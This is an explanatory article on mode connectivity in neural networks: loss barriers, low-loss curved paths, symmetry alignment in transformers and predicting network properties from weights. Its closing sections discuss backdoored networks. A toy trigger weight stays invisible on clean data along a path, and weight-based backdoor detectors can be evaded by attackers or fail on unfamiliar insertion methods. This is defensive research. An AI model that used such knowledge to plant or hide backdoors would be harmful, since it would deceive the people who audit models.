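The simplest path between two sets of weights, A and B, is the straight line λA + (1 − λ)B, where λ runs from 0 to 1. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define the loss barrier on this line as

max over λ of L(λA + (1 − λ)B) − [λL(A) + (1 − λ)L(B)]

This is the most the loss rises above a straight line between its values at A and B. If it is close to zero, A and B are linearly connected.

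Independently trained networks are usually separated by a barrier of high error on the straight line between their weights. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues trained pairs of image networks on CIFAR-10, starting from different random weights. On the line between two VGG-16 networks, test error rose to 90 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. It reached 80 per cent between two ResNets and 66 per cent between two wider ResNets.

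A barrier can appear between two networks that compute the same function, simply because their units are in a different order. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂). In copy A, the first unit handles x₁ with an outgoing weight of 1, and the second handles x₂ with an outgoing weight of −1. In copy B, the units are swapped. Halfway between the copies, both units have incoming weights of (½, ½) and an outgoing weight of 0, so the network outputs zero for every input.

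### Curved paths of low loss

Garipov and colleagues looked for curves that avoid the barrier. Their method trains a single bend point θ and leaves the two networks fixed:

1. Place θ halfway between A and B.
2. Draw a random number t between 0 and 1, and compute the point (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²B, which lies on a smooth curve from A to B.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point and use it to move θ downhill.
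4. Repeat until θ settles.

In the one-unit network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the weights (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) both have zero loss, but the loss halfway between them is about 6.2. The loss on the curve with θ at (0, 0) never exceeds about 0.025.

That curve follows the valley created by rescaling, so the function hardly changes along it. The predictions did change along the curves between image networks, although training loss and test error stayed nearly constant. For a ResNet on CIFAR-100, averaging the predictions of the network at one end of the curve and the network 40 per cent of the way along it reduced test error as much as averaging those of two independently trained networks. Averaging would not have reduced the error if both points on the curve had computed the same function.

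*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) found similar paths at the same time, using a method from chemistry. The method places a chain of networks between A and B and moves each one to lower its loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that none slides towards the ends. It then evens out the spacing and adds networks wherever the loss rises too high between neighbours. The team connected ten trained networks of each design, and the table gives some of the averages.

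| Data | Network | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One convolutional layer, 12 channels | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-100 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |
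| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 23.7% | 24.6% |

The training loss roughly doubled along the ResNet-20 paths, but this rise is tiny compared with an untrained network's loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10. The measured rises are upper limits, since a better search might find paths with lower loss.

Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare units make these paths possible. In the two-unit network above, the units cannot swap roles without disturbing the output, but a third unit with an outgoing weight of zero allows it:

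1. The spare unit copies the second unit's incoming weights and gradually takes over its outgoing weight. The output stays the same because the two units are identical.
2. The second unit is now idle, so it can change its incoming weights freely. It copies the first unit and takes over from it.
3. The first unit, now idle, takes over from the spare.

### Aligning units before measuring

Reordering the units of network B to match those of network A can also remove a barrier. The standard procedure compares every unit in a layer of A with every unit in the same layer of B, finds the one-to-one matching with the greatest total similarity, reorders B's units to match, and moves on to the next layer. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that straight-line connections usually fail between raw weights but often appear after correcting for symmetries.

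Pittorino and colleagues used alignment to compare good and bad minima. They trained dense networks, small convolutional networks and VGG16 on up to three image datasets. Replicated training gave the flattest minima, ordinary SGD gave sharper ones, and the bad starts of Liu and colleagues gave the sharpest, which also generalised worst. They then rescaled and aligned the networks and followed the shortest path between them that keeps every hidden unit at its standard length. They measured training error along the path instead of loss, because rescaling the last layer changes the loss but not the predicted classes.

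After alignment and rescaling, the barriers were consistently lowest between two flat solutions, highest between two bad ones, and in between for mixed pairs. Flat solutions also lay closer together than sharp ones. These patterns were unstable or invisible before alignment and rescaling. Direct barriers did not always disappear. In VGG16, training error still rose to around 20 per cent between two of the flattest solutions.

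They then took the midpoint of each aligned pair, trained it with SGD until it fitted the data, and joined it to both ends. With few exceptions, these one-bend paths had almost no training error, even between a good minimum and a bad one. In VGG16 the error stayed below 0.1 per cent for every kind of pair. The trained midpoints were closer to the flatter end.

These bad minima are therefore not isolated from other solutions. The pattern resembles the star-shaped solution sets of the perceptron models, with robust solutions in the middle and sharper ones further out, though the study sampled only five pairs of each kind. Solutions looked less connected in deep networks with binary weights. Aligning the networks and routing the path between them through a trained midpoint lowered the barriers, but considerable barriers remained, especially in the convolutional network.

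### Alignment in transformers

Transformers have more symmetries, so reordering units is not enough. For example, rotating the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer leaves its function unchanged if the weights that read from and write to that vector are rotated to match. Theus and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the best combination of rotations and reorderings. Each step transforms one network without changing its function, picks a random point near the middle of the line between the two networks, and adjusts the transformation to lower the loss there.

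Li and Shen extended the method to larger models by transforming both networks at once (*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, 2026). They proved that this adds no new alignments, so the improvement must come from making the search easier.

| Network | Data | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.00 | Theus and colleagues |
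| Small GPT-2 | Books | 4.35 | 0.41 | Theus and colleagues |
| Large vision transformer | ImageNet | 6.47 | 0.66 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia-160M | Wikipedia text | 6.28 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia-1B | Wikipedia text | 4.60 | 0.23 | Li and Shen |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and a barrier of B multiplies it by e^B. Before alignment, perplexity at the worst point between the two Pythia-1B models was about 100 times its level at the ends, and alignment reduced this to 1.3 times.

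The size of the barrier depends heavily on how the weights are aligned. When Theus and colleagues allowed only reorderings instead of the rotation, a barrier of 0.45 remained on CIFAR-10. For Pythia-1B, matching the weights by similarity alone left a barrier of 4.75, slightly higher than with no alignment. A high barrier may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right alignment. Li and Shen still found a much higher barrier in OLMo-7B than in a Pythia model of similar size. A better alignment might lower it too, although they suggest that differences in training data, starting weights or optimisation may be responsible.

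Both studies connected ordinary models that worked well. They show that much of the apparent separation between such models comes from symmetry, but they did not test whether a good model connects as easily to a bad or backdoored one.

### Low training loss does not preserve behaviour

A path can have low training loss throughout while the network's behaviour on other inputs changes completely. In the three-weight perceptron, (1, 1, 1) was right on every unseen pattern and (1, 1, −1) was wrong on every one. If the weights can take any value, the straight line between them is (1, 1, t), with t running from 1 to −1. The sums for the two training patterns are 2 + t and 2 − t, which are always positive, so every point on the line fits the training data. The sum for each unseen pattern is t, so test error jumps from 0 to 100 per cent as t passes zero, with no barrier in the training loss. Relative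 to the length of the weights, the training margin is greatest at t = 0, the point where test error jumps.

Networks that rely on different cues can be connected in the same way. Suppose an animal's shape and the background behind it both predict the label perfectly in the training photographs. A linear classifier that gives a weight of 1 − t to shape and t to background is right on every training photograph for any t between 0 and 1. Once t exceeds ½, it misclassifies every animal that appears against the wrong background. If two linear classifiers fit the same data, so does every classifier on the straight line between them. This need not hold for deep networks, so a barrier that remains between two of them after careful alignment might be a sign that they work differently.

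Test error changed little along the paths that Draxler and colleagues found, but both ends of those paths generalised well. On a path from a minimum that generalises well to one that generalises badly, test error must change, even if training error stays low throughout. Wang, Wang and Wang (2026) also caution, in *Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality*, that low-loss paths do not prove that all generalising solutions form a single connected surface.

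A backdoor can be even harder to notice along a path. If the perceptron has a fourth input that is 0 on clean data and 1 when the trigger is present, the weights (1, 1, 1, 0) are clean, while (1, 1, 1, −10) give −1 whenever the trigger appears. Every point on the line between them gives the same answers on all clean inputs, including unseen ones. Training loss, test error, sharpness and local volume are constant along the line if they depend only on the network's outputs on clean data. Real triggers usually cover pixels that clean images also use, so a real backdoor may leave some trace in these measurements.

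The same freedom might help a defender. Pittorino and colleagues mention that Zhao et al. studied paths in connection with adversarial attacks in 2020 and proposed using them to repair tampered networks. Training a path on clean data doesn't require the backdoor to be preserved, so networks in the middle of the path may have lost it. But they may also keep it. In the perceptron example, the fourth weight has a gradient of zero on clean data, so training would leave it at −10. This kind of repair works only if the clean data, or a penalty such as weight decay, changes the weights that the trigger depends on.

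### Classifiers that take weights as input

Even when two sets of weights behave identically on clean data, the weights differ. In the perceptron example, the −10 is visible in the weights. A classifier could learn to recognise such signs from many trained networks.

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 small image networks. They chose each network's settings at random, from options that included five datasets, three optimisers, four activation functions and four ways of drawing the starting weights. They saved each network at 20 points during training, which gave 320,000 snapshots. They then trained other networks, called meta-classifiers, to predict the settings from the weights.

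A meta-classifier given all 92,868 weights of a fixed network design predicted every tested setting except batch size fairly accurately. A much simpler linear classifier, given only summary statistics of each layer such as the mean, variance and percentiles, was nearly as accurate for the dataset, optimiser and activation function. Information about the dataset was mainly in the first layer's filters, which detect edges, and information about the optimiser was mainly in the biases of the convolutional layers.

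Other meta-classifiers used only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5 per cent of a typical network, from a random position in networks of varying design. They still predicted many training settings well, and were best at predicting how the starting weights had been drawn. Traces of training are therefore spread throughout the weights.

These traces show how a network was trained, which is a separate question from whether it generalises. Eilertsen and colleagues predicted test accuracy from the training settings, not the weights. Before training the meta-classifiers, they also removed networks that had failed to learn.

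In *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse* (2024), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues summarised the weights of 13,000 of these networks by cutting each list of weights into 32 stretches and recording the distribution of values in each. On a map of these summaries, networks of similar accuracy often formed clusters, but one cluster contained two MNIST networks with test accuracies of 99.0 and 19.6 per cent. They take this as a sign that good and bad minima can lie close together in weight space.

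The example shows only that networks with similar weight statistics can perform very differently. The summary discards the order of the weights within each stretch, so two networks can have similar summaries and still be far apart in weight space. The weaker network may also have failed to fit its training data, in which case it is not a bad minimum.

### Predicting test accuracy

Weights can predict test accuracy very well under favourable conditions. Schürholt (2024) tested this in *Hyper-Representations* on collections of networks that shared a design and a task and differed only in their random seeds. A linear formula applied to the raw weights predicted accuracy with an R² above 0.9 on the easier collections, as long as all the networks had been aligned. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

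When the test networks were not aligned, R² fell far below zero in many cases. A linear formula gives each position in the list of weights a fixed meaning, but because of symmetry, networks that compute the same function can have different weights in the same position. In the two-unit network above, the first unit's outgoing weight is 1 in copy A and −1 in copy B. A single layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, so no collection of networks can cover them all.

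The large number of dimensions adds to the problem because independent random points in a high-dimensional space are almost all equally far apart, so distance is a poor guide to which networks are alike. Schürholt compared the distance between pairs of networks with the similarity of their internal activity. For aligned networks, the correlation ranged in strength from 0.1 to 0.78 and was weaker for larger models and harder tasks. When the units were randomly reordered, it fell almost to zero. Schürholt concludes that working directly with raw weights is unwise.

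One reply is to use features that do not depend on the order of the units. Layer statistics have this property, and Schürholt found that they predict accuracy equally well with or without alignment:

| Networks trained on | Aligned | Units reordered | 10% noise added to weights | 30% noise added to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | R² of 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.972 | −0.119 |
| SVHN | R² of 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.955 | −2.302 |

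The statistics remove the symmetry because reordering does not change them, but the last column shows that predictions based on them still fail badly when the weights change in a way that the original collection did not include.

A more flexible approach builds the symmetry into the model that takes the weights as input. The model can apply the same function g to the weights of every hidden unit and add up the results, Σ g(unit i), which gives the same total in any order. Wang and colleagues describe set encoders of this kind, which treat a layer as an unordered set of units, and other encoders that treat the whole network as a graph. They warn that set encoders may miss relations between distant layers. A third option is to train the model on many reordered copies of each network until the order no longer matters. Schürholt used a similar approach to learn representations of weights and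 reports that they retain their predictive power on larger networks and on designs not seen in training.

### Detecting backdoors in unfamiliar networks

Defenders can use the same approach to look for backdoors. They train many clean and many backdoored networks, then train a classifier to tell the two apart by their weights. Schürholt notes that another lab has extended the learned representations to this task. Such a classifier could in principle find backdoors that measurements on clean data miss. Local volume, one of these measurements, has revealed a poisoned network but has not been tested on backdoors.

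A detector's success on networks like those it was trained on is weak evidence that it will work on others. Eilertsen and colleagues tested on held-out networks that came from the same datasets, optimisers and range of designs as their training networks. If a backdoor detector is tested this way, its training and test networks contain the same kinds of trigger, inserted by the same method. The detector may have learned to recognise a side effect of that method, such as an extra round of training, and could miss a backdoor inserted differently. A stronger test would use types of trigger, training method and network design that were absent from the detector's training data, and would let an attacker who knows about the detector try to evade it.

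Even a detector that passes this test cannot catch every backdoor, because under standard cryptographic assumptions an attacker can plant some that no efficient method can detect.

False alarms are also a problem when scanning many networks. Wang and colleagues count more than a million public sets of trained weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean networks would raise about 10,000 false alarms there. If one network in 1,000 had a backdoor and the detector caught 99 per cent of them, only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct.
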